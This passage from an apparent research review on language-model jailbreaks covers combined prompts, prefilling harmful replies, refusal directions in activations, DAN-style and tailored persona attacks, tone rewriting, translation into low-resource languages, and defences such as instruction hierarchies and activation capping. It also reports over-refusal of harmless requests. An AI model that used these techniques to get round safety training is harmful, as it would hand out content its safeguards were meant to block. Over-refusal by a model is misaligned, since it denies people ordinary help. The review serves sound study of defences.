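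Some of this difference would appear even if structure had no effect, because a model may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Broomfield and colleagues also counted any StrongREJECT score above zero as a success, which is a low threshold. But chance probably doesn't explain a split as lopsided as the one on Claude 3 Opus. Mismatched generalisation predicts such a difference, but not which structure a model will be more vulnerable to. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was slightly more vulnerable to single images than to several.

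The study also found the opposite error, with one Claude Sonnet model refusing 69% of harmless requests presented as images in unusual formats. A low success rate on unfamiliar input can mean the model refuses the format, as Claude v1.3 did with the unicorn.

### Combined attacks

The strongest attacks in the 2023 experiment combined several techniques, and Wei and colleagues thought combinations might be the hardest attacks to defend against because there are so many of them. It is less clear that techniques reinforce one another. On GPT-4, the prescribed opening, the rules and Base64 succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests. If those successes were independent, trying the three separately would succeed at least once on

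1 − (0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66) ≈ 61%

of requests. The combined prompt reached 56%. On Claude the same calculation gives 48%, and the combined prompt reached 66%, so there the techniques may have helped one another. With 32 requests, neither gap is decisive. The attacker does gain something in both cases, since one message does the work of three.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested jailbreaks on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% for an individual technique to 71.4% when they combined an educational framing, an expert persona and an extra task for the model to perform. They take this as evidence that safety training had covered the techniques individually but not together.

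The experiment is too small to establish that. The team prepared 70 requests in seven categories of harm, but the percentages match one category out of seven and five out of seven. The educational framing and the extra task reached five categories without the persona, so the persona added nothing measurable. The breakdown also gives a result for only one of the three techniques by itself, so it is unclear whether the model would have withstood either of the other two alone.

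Shida and colleagues propose that the combination overloads the model's capacity to reason about safety, but they did not measure any such load. Competing objectives could explain the result equally well, because each added instruction is another reason to comply. More generally, either of the two explanations can often be fitted to an attack after it has worked.

Peláez-González and colleagues try to make the distinction firmer by defining each weakness through the training data. They imagine scoring every reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and separately for harmfulness. They place competing objectives in the region where the preference data contain replies that are both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalisation in the region that pretraining covered but the preference data did not. Someone with the data could in principle check which region a prompt falls in, but outsiders rarely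 have it, and the paper sorts published attacks without running that check.

The category of some attacks also depends on the definition used. Wei and colleagues use competing objectives to explain why it works to tell the model how to begin its reply. In a closely related attack, the attacker writes the start of the reply, and Peláez-González and colleagues classify this as mismatched generalisation. Experiments on the opening words of replies suggest that both descriptions are partly right.

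### The first few words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. They gave each pair the same harmful replies and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

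The probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* is a product:

π(*h* | *x*) = π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₂ … *h*ₙ | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero by making only its first token, *h*₁, improbable. If something then gets the model past that token, the rest of the response is as likely as it was before training.

Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always begins its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, training almost never penalises what it would write after a different beginning. In this sense, safety training does not cover half-written harmful replies, and the model's tendency to finish them comes from pretraining.

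Qi and colleagues tested how the opening words of a reply affect whether the rest is harmful. Without safety training, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The chat version gave no harmful replies to the plain requests, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40. Users of a chat window generally cannot write the start of a reply for the model, although some developer interfaces have allowed it. Chat users can instead get the model to write the opening itself by telling it how to begin.

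The team then trained the chat model on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. Attack success fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. On the same set of requests, success with computed suffixes fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

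Later work has found other ways to extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard preference training did. The suppression was 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

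*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Training a model to refuse abruptly after three kinds of unfinished harmful text made it more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out of training. A model can evidently learn to break off a reply in one setting without learning to do so in others. The training also helped more with complete prompts than with the unfinished ones it targeted. The paper attributes this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and the pretrained habit of continuing a text coherently, another case of competing objectives.

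### Refusal inside the model

All of the evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for a set *H* of harmful requests, did the same for a set *B* of harmless ones, and took the difference:

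**r** = mean of **a**(*x*) over *H* − mean of **a**(*x*) over *B*,

where **a**(*x*) is the activation for request *x* at a chosen layer, just before the reply begins. The result is a direction in the space of activations.

In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, answering that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction permanently barely changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests.

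Arditi and colleagues also examined only one computed suffix, on the smallest model. Adding it to harmful requests reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to this direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The team presents these findings as preliminary.

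Later work has corrected the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to a review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests with missing information. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

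Yet adding any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. Erasing the safety direction removed refusals of harmful requests but left between 30% and 50% of some other kinds of refusal. For jailbreaks, a weaker version of the original finding therefore still holds. Refusal of harmful requests has a simple internal control, although it is not the only one.

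### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent danger or harm instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. At the last token of the user's request, activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse.

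To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the team gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no.

A reader of the team's forum post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "no" is not the same as refusing to answer, so the test did not show the refusal direction producing a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by promoting refusal words whose meaning depends on context. But if the direction promotes the word "no", an unchanged "no" is weak evidence that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same. The result for the harmfulness direction does not have this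 weakness.

This distinction can be used to test the two explanations from 2023. Under competing objectives, a model should represent the request as harmful but still not refuse, whereas under mismatched generalisation it should not represent the request as harmful at all. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak and found similar patterns in a Qwen model. Roughly as the two explanations predict, activity with a persona prompt stayed high along the harmfulness direction and fell along the refusal direction, while requests disguised as code produced low activity along both, close to the level of harmless prompts.

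The third kind of jailbreak fits less well. PAIR prompts, in which a second model rewrites the request, lowered activity along the harmfulness direction but raised it along the refusal direction, and the model answered anyway. High activity along the refusal direction is evidently not always enough to produce a refusal.

Another, simpler explanation of the persona result is that the harmfulness direction may be partly detecting alarming words, which a persona prompt usually leaves in place and code can break up. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post on another family of open models, warns that such directions can respond to superficial wording and still do well on tests that resemble the data used to find them. Testing this explanation would require persona prompts that describe the harmful request without its usual vocabulary.

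Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm recognition return once the model starts writing, strongly for the persona and PAIR prompts and more weakly for code. By then, models tend to finish the reply, as the experiments on opening words showed. The team retrained the models so that activity along the harmfulness and refusal directions rises together, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each of two models, and over-refusal fell slightly.

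### Whether scale fixes the problem

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not remove either weakness. In a larger model trained for the same objective, refusal still competes with pretrained habits, and safety training has to cover every new ability. For example, they found that a Base64 attack succeeded on 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoding, and on 34% of requests to GPT-4, which could. But the success rate of the most effective role-play prompt fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4. GPT-4 had also had more safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

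Newer models resist many of these prompts far better, as a later section describes. But developers also changed their training methods and added guard models in the same period, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Qi and colleagues and Chua and colleagues cut attack success rates several-fold by retraining models without making them larger, which supports the view that training matters more than size.

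The same results count against a stronger suggestion in the 2023 paper, that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training and that a full solution might have to begin in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of a new kind removed most of one weakness, though computed suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests.

The paper recommends safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it. It could block everything it cannot decode, but then it would also block harmless messages.

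Broomfield and colleagues tested a safeguard built on this principle. A model at least as capable as the protected model rewrites each prompt in plain English, and the system refuses the original if the protected model refuses the rewrite. With GPT-4o in both roles, attack success on two kinds of image prompt fell from 44% to 6%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13% to 17%. Another safeguard, NeMo Guardrails, also using GPT-4o, held attack success to 7% but refused 42% of the harmless prompts. The two safeguards used the same model but differed greatly in over-refusal, so equal capability was not enough to make a good safeguard.

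A developer can also get parity by using the protected model's own activations to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness direction, and it was 75% accurate on persuasion prompts sent to a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. But a detector that checks activations only on the prompt could miss the code-disguised requests, even though it uses the same model. The model decoded these requests well enough to answer them, yet showed little activity along the harmfulness direction while processing them.

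Checking for harm while the model is replying may help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm becomes easier to detect as a harmful reply gets longer, if the developer inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn and reads the model's activations at those tokens. Activations at the ordinary words of the reply gave a much weaker signal.

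## Personas and role-play

When a user asks a model to play a character, the model may reveal information it would normally withhold, because the character would know that information and the role doesn't include the model's usual restrictions.

Models play characters well because predicting the next line of a novel or an interview in pretraining requires predicting what that particular speaker would say. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary chatbot as one more character, a helpful and harmless "Assistant" that later training teaches the model to play by default. If this is right, refusing is part of the Assistant character, and a model playing a different character may follow that character's supposed rules instead. The instruction to stay in character also conflicts with refusing, which is a case of competing objectives. This account fits the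 finding by Chua and colleagues that persona prompts weaken a model's internal refusal signal more than its harm signal.

Defences against persona prompts have to allow for ordinary role-play, which is popular and mostly harmless, so developers can't simply train models to refuse all of it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) collects Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. These users write fan fiction, rehearse plots and get past writer's block, and one describes putting a worrying television character through therapy.

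### Three forms

The oldest form of persona jailbreak uses a fixed character, typically an imaginary AI with no restrictions. The user pastes in the same description every time and adds whatever question the model has refused.

In the second form, the user picks a character to suit the request, so the character has to change with the request. A visitor who wants the quiz answers might ask the guide to play a retired quizmaster who loves to reminisce about his questions.

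In the third form, the visitor asks for a story, such as a scene in which two quizmasters check tomorrow's answers. The guide can narrate the scene without pretending to be anyone and give the answers as dialogue. In nested fiction such as DeepInception, the request becomes a plot detail several narrators removed from the user. Success is hard to measure because judges disagree about whether a scene contains a usable answer or only something that looks like one.

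*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies 448 jailbreak prompts from online forums. In 218 of them, the model simulates another AI, or a version of itself with more privileges or the opposite rules. Another 141 use role-play, either with a defined persona or in an imagined scenario. The two groups make up 80% of the prompts.

The team sent the prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and had people label the replies. If anything short of a refusal counts as a success, prompts that simulated an AI worked 27% of the time and role-play prompts 24%, against 20% for prompts that only dictated the form of the answer. Prompts that combined strategies reached 29%. Results varied far more within each category than between the category averages, so a prompt's category is a poor predictor of whether it will work.

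Yu and colleagues also altered parts of the strongest prompt in the collection, which involved two fictional characters, to see which ones mattered. Renaming the characters made little difference. Removing the passages that described the AI character as amoral, or those that forbade it to refuse, cut the success rate by almost half, so the fictional setting evidently accounted for only part of the prompt's success. These results come from one prompt, tested on requests for misinformation.

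### The fixed characters of 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, mostly from labels that users had given them. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with each other.

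Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt, 632 posted only one, though 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The prompts fell into 131 families with similar wording, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. The earliest and most widespread family was DAN, short for "do anything now", a character supposedly free of ChatGPT's rules. It appeared on Reddit in January 2023, and the last new variant in the collection dates from October.

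For the main test, the team took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and combined them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked every question five times with every prompt on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

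The 55 prompts had an average success rate of 68.5% on both of those models. But GPT-3.5 also answered 41% of the plain requests, because the questions included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which it rarely refused. Questions about illegal activity give a better idea of the prompts' effect, because the plain requests worked only 5% of the time. On those questions, the average jailbreak prompt worked 52% of the time and the best one worked every time.

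On subjects where the model already answered most questions, a persona could make it answer fewer. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying and 90% of the same questions with a jailbreak prompt. In one case, it refused to write campaign emails because they had nothing to do with its character's purpose.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in per cent.

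| GPT-3.5 version | Plain request | 55 common prompts, average | Best of the 55 | 129 rarer prompts, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 |

In the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) worked less than 10% of the time. The plain request now worked four times as often as the average jailbreak prompt. Fixed personas still score lower than plain requests in recent tests.

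The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside one of the known prompts. Shen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. It responded to the known prompts rather than to harm in the question, much as Claude v1.3 had refused a question about a unicorn.

Such a safeguard depends on familiar wording. Light rewording, such as machine-translating the prompts into Chinese and back, raised average success from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt's success from 48% to as much as 86%. The average never returned to the 68.5% measured before the update, so the update kept a good part of its effect. Three of the 129 rarer prompts still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording.

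Separate filters helped less. On the March version, OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points, and two other filters lowered it by 3 and 2. But the moderation tool lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 points.

Persona prompts are hard to filter by meaning. When Shen and colleagues mapped all their prompts by similarity of meaning, most jailbreaks appeared near ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or a story. Length is also a poor guide. Jailbreak prompts were about one and a half times as long as the rest, but the correlation between length and success was only 0.16, which could be chance with 55 prompts. Yu and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation of 0.21, which was statistically significant.

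### Ninety-two people try it

Collections like these contain prompts that somebody thought worth sharing, so they don't show how hard it is to write one. Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before, half of whom rated themselves as knowledgeable about jailbreaks. Participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked, and half of each group could use ChatGPT for help.

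Of the 46 novices, 39 began with a plain request, and all of these requests failed. Some novices got only refusals, and the self-described experts got detailed stories more often. But many novices succeeded, and some came up with role-play without having seen an example.

The novices' prompts were also more varied than the experts'. Forty-one of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, sometimes down to the character's name. Novices invented one approach that presented the fake story as a way of protecting people, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, although a study of this size could miss a modest one.

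The task was easy because a fake news story is already a kind of fiction and needs no technical knowledge that the model might withhold or get wrong. GPT-3.5 was also less resistant than GPT-4 in the same paper. The study shows that ordinary users could get past an early chatbot's mild refusal, but not that anyone can jailbreak any model for any task.

Repeated revision could replace most of the skill needed to write a jailbreak prompt. Yu and colleagues later built a program that revised failed prompts from the study for up to 100 rounds each, and 729 of the 766 eventually succeeded.

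### Characters chosen for the request

Developers can learn to recognise DAN, but they won't have seen a character written for a single request. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, tested such characters on 43 kinds of prohibited content, with one question for each. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B, and from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2. The team had developed the prompts on GPT-4, but the same characters also worked on the other two models.

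These figures probably understate the harm, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful replies in a sample that people had labelled. But they may overstate how often a persona defeats a refusal, because some of the questions were innocent. One asked for lesser-known facts about current events, which any chatbot would answer harmlessly, but GPT-4 answered with conspiracy theories when given a persona. The harm came from the persona rather than the question, so under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, there was no refusal to get around.

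That may be why the method worked best in categories where the character's opinions are themselves the harmful content. Averaged over the three models, it produced harmful replies 96% of the time for xenophobia, 83% for disinformation and 81% for sexism, compared with 46% across all categories.

Lu and colleagues tested prompts from the same line of work on three newer open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With 1,100 combinations of persona and question, the models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. None was a frontier model, and the team turned off Qwen's reasoning, so the results don't extend to the best current systems.

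A further experiment by Lu and colleagues separates the effect of moving away from the Assistant persona from the effect of adopting a bad character. The model first played one of 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, then received a harmful question in the second turn. It answered harmfully more often when the role had moved its activations further from the Assistant, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the Assistant. So distance makes harmful behaviour possible, but the character's morals also affect whether it happens.

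The attacker's level of access also matters. For GPT-4 and Vicuna, Shah and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, which ordinary chat users cannot change. Claude 2 had no system prompt at the time, so they put the persona in the user's message, and the attack worked best on that model.

### When the character changes during a conversation

In a role-play product, the operator assigns the model a character, and the model may fail by breaking character. *RoleBreak* (2024) treats this "character hallucination" as a kind of jailbreak and gives two causes. The character's material may barely cover what the user asks about, or the request may conflict with the role, such as asking a medieval knight to repair a telephone. The paper used simple methods to induce the failure in a test set built around these causes, and found that existing remedies had clear limits.

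Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, studied the same weakness in assistants with an assigned personality, such as a patient tutor. The system prompt sets the personality, and the attacker fills the user's side of the conversation with material that implies the opposite one. The model then takes a personality questionnaire, which scores five traits from 1 to 5. Success is

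100 / (4*m*) × Σᵢ max(0, *d*ᵢ × (*after*ᵢ − *before*ᵢ)),

where *m* is the number of traits the attacker wants to change, and *d*ᵢ is +1 for a trait to raise and −1 for one to lower. If the attacker wants a less agreeable tutor and its agreeableness falls from 5 to 2, the score is 100 × 3/4, or 75%.

On one standard questionnaire, this method scored 90% on GPT-4o and 96% on DeepSeek-V3. Filling the conversation with unrelated text scored at most 7%, so the conversation's length alone does not explain the high scores. The scores don't measure compliance with harmful requests. They may also exaggerate the change in behaviour, because the attacker's messages resemble questionnaire items and the model may partly be continuing a pattern of answers. In realistic scenarios from tutoring, mental health support and customer service, the shift was no more than about 30%.

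For comparison, Sandhan and colleagues adapted older jailbreak methods to the same task. A DAN-style character moved GPT-4o by 0% and DeepSeek-V3 by 92%. Nested fiction had a more even effect, moving all eight models by between 30% and 70%. Since GPT-4o could be moved by other means, its resistance to the DAN-style prompt looks like the result of training against that particular form.

The team tried three prompt-level defences. Adding examples of the original personality slowed the change but didn't stop it. A warning against manipulation worked best at first but failed once the attacker had added enough material. Paraphrasing the user's messages was unreliable because the paraphrase sometimes kept the hostile meaning.

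A model's character can also drift without an attack. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that the three open models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but it predicted the change from the previous turn poorly.

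So a conversation can also return the model to its Assistant persona. In one example, Qwen took on the persona of a broker in inside information and answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for ordinary explanations, the model's activations returned to their normal range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

### Changing the tone of the request

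Attackers can also leave the model's persona unchanged and vary their own tone, for example by sounding frightened or flattering when they make a harmful request. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests from three public datasets in 11 such tones and sent them to 16 models. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, the attack success rate on Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.5% to 63% for requests from HarmBench.

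Much of that rise seems to come from the number of attempts. Averaged over the 16 models, the plain HarmBench requests succeeded 10.4% of the time and the rewritten ones 36.1%. But no single tone exceeded 13.8%, and the 11 tones averaged 7.4%, less than the plain requests. The 36.1% figure appears to count a request as answered if any of its 11 versions got an answer. A fair comparison would have used 11 neutral paraphrases of each request.

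Prompts with a curious, fearful or compassionate tone succeeded on 12% to 14% of the HarmBench requests, while scolding or threatening prompts succeeded on less than 3%. Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate a gentle or anxious tone with people who deserve help, and that safety training has concentrated on openly harmful wording.

Panda and Rai's defence has GPT-4.1 rewrite each message in a neutral tone before the chat model reads it. On Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the attack success rate on the HarmBench requests from 63% to 14%. They take the drop as evidence that tone causes the jailbreaks, but the rewriting must have removed more than tone. On requests from the collection by Shen and colleagues, attacks on the same model succeeded 14.6% of the time after rewriting, compared with 59.6% for the original wording. GPT-4.1 may have softened the requests themselves. It also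 wrote the tonal versions and judged the replies, so any quirk of that model affects every step.

The tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how much the rewriting interferes with legitimate writing. It could interfere a lot, because someone who asks for help with a frightened character's letter, for example, needs the rewriting to preserve the fear. Panda and Rai also did not test attackers who know about the rewriting and plan around it.

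### Ranking instructions by their source

A more general defence trains the model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argue that models are easy to hijack because they give the same authority to the developer's system prompt, the user's messages and text from web pages. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise the system prompt, then the user's messages, then outside text.

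The training data cover two situations. In the first, the lower-ranking instruction agrees with the higher one. The team splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and places them at different levels. The model learns to produce the same poem as if the whole request had come from the top level. In the second, the instructions conflict, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranking one were absent, or to refuse if that leaves no sensible answer.

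If the museum's system prompt limits the guide to discussing the exhibits and a visitor tells it that it is now the quizmaster, the guide should keep discussing the exhibits. If the system prompt instead lets visitors choose the guide's character, the visitor's request is consistent with it, and the guide should play the quizmaster.

Training on these examples raised robustness by up to 63% over a model that had the same training without them. Robustness also rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including a gain of more than 30% on jailbreaks. Writing the ranking into the system prompt without any training worked much less well.

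The jailbreak result is hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues say that they deliberately left jailbreak data out of the training, but one of their examples of instructions the model should refuse is a user telling it to become DAN. The training may therefore have covered fixed personas. According to the appendix, the jailbreak tests also put the attack in the system message, which the model had learned to obey first. If so, the model didn't resist these attacks by ranking the user below the developer, and the training may have made it more cautious in general.

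The model followed most harmless instructions nearly as well as before, but it did worse on two tests, one of harmless questions about the system prompt and one of harmless requests in jailbreak wording. Much of that wording is role-play, so some legitimate role-play probably suffered as well, though Wallace and colleagues did not measure fiction separately.

Better training in ranking instructions won't stop every persona attack, because ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, and a persona prompt often doesn't conflict with any. For example, if a writing product's system prompt tells the model to play whatever characters the user invents, a request to play a villain is consistent with it. And when the attacker writes the system prompt, as Shah and colleagues did on GPT-4, a model that ranked instructions perfectly would give the persona priority. The model still needs to be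 trained to refuse harmful requests regardless of who is asking or which character it is playing.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. It trains models on pairs of better and worse replies and weights each violation by severity, so overriding a platform's safety rules counts for more than overriding a lower-ranking preference. This could help with writing products if the platform's rules rank above the developer's, but it doesn't help a model decide which of a villain's lines break those rules.

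### Holding the model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tried to stop models from changing character by working on their internal activations. They had three open models each play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the replies in which it took the part. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Roles such as reviewer and consultant lie near the Assistant end of the axis, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

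Pushing the activations towards the Assistant made persona jailbreaks much less successful. A constant push is crude, though, because it also acts on replies that were fine. The team therefore used a rule that leaves a reply alone unless it strays too far:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the direction of the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is how far *h* extends along *v*, and *τ* is the lowest value allowed for ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. If *τ* is 10, an activation with a value of 12 stays as it is. For an activation with a value of 6, min(6 − 10, 0) = −4, so the rule adds 4 units of *v* to bring the value up to 10.

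The team calls this activation capping and applied it at every token, to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the broker example, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful questions or suggested legal alternatives.

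The attacks initially succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut still leaves roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The result is also somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the layers and the threshold by their performance on these same tests. The team did not test personas designed to get around the cap. Only someone who runs the model can apply the cap, so companies that rent a model through an interface cannot use it.

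Lu and colleagues did not test how their defence affects fiction, but there are reasons to expect it to make fiction worse. They set *τ* at about the Assistant's average, so much in-character writing should fall below it. Requests for a particular author's voice moved models away from the Assistant, although requests for general help with writing mostly did not. The broker example is ambiguous on this point, because a model that plays the part without the crimes is safe but may be useless to a crime novelist.

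*Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks a model's activations into smaller components, called features, and changes them one at a time. Some of the features that separate the Assistant from story-telling also moved the model between the Assistant and a role-play persona. If story-telling and role-play share mechanisms in the model, a cap that suppresses personas could also make stories flatter. A fairly simple test would be to have readers compare capped and uncapped fiction written from harmless requests.

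The axis may also fit some languages better than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed a direction for the assistant character in many languages and compared it with the English Assistant Axis. The cosine similarity was 0.725 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.604 for low-resource ones. A cap tuned on English conversations could therefore give less protection to a model answering in another language. Recalculating the axis for each language may not be enough, because an axis computed in the same language did no better for the low-resource group, at 0.596.

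## Translation into less common languages

Translation is another case of mismatched generalisation. Developers write most of their safety examples in English, so a chat model can learn a language during pretraining without being trained on any refusals in it. A developer can block Base64 messages and lose very little, but a museum-guide chatbot that refuses everything in Welsh is useless to people who speak Welsh.

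### The 79% figure

In the best-known result for this family, translation raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages. They sent each translation once to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with sampling randomness turned off, and translated the replies back into English. People labelled each reply as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. The table gives the results in per cent.

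| Language of the request | Success | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 79.0 | – | – |
| Any of four mid-resource languages | 21.9 | – | – |
| Any of four high-resource languages | 11.0 | – | – |

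The 79% is an any-variant rate, which counts a request as a success if it worked in at least one of the four languages. If the museum guide had an independent 30% chance of answering a question in each of four languages, the any-variant rate would be 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%. The same calculation with the four measured rates gives 84%. The observed 79% is a little lower, probably because some requests were hard in all four languages.

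The finding holds after this correction. With one attempt per request in each language, the success rate still rises from 1% in English to 53% in Zulu. The mid-resource and high-resource groups also had four attempts per request but succeeded much less often. On the same requests, a popular English role-play prompt succeeded 56% of the time, so Zulu alone did about as well as one of the strongest handwritten jailbreaks of the period.

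However, the answers were often poorer. Yong and colleagues noticed that the role-play prompt produced more detailed instructions. Many of the unclear replies only identified the language or translated the request into English, and in one case GPT-4 mistook a computer script for a theatre script.

### Attackers and ordinary speakers

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates intentional from unintentional cases, because most people who write to a chatbot in a language such as Bengali are not attacking it. In the intentional case, an attacker combines a translated request with a known jailbreak prompt. In the unintentional case, someone asks a harmful question in their own language without trying to get around the model's safety training, but the training fails anyway.

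The researchers sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of it, medium-resource ones between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource ones less than 0.1%. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages, three from each group. GPT-4 judged the replies after they were machine-translated into English. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies in the unintentional case.

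| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
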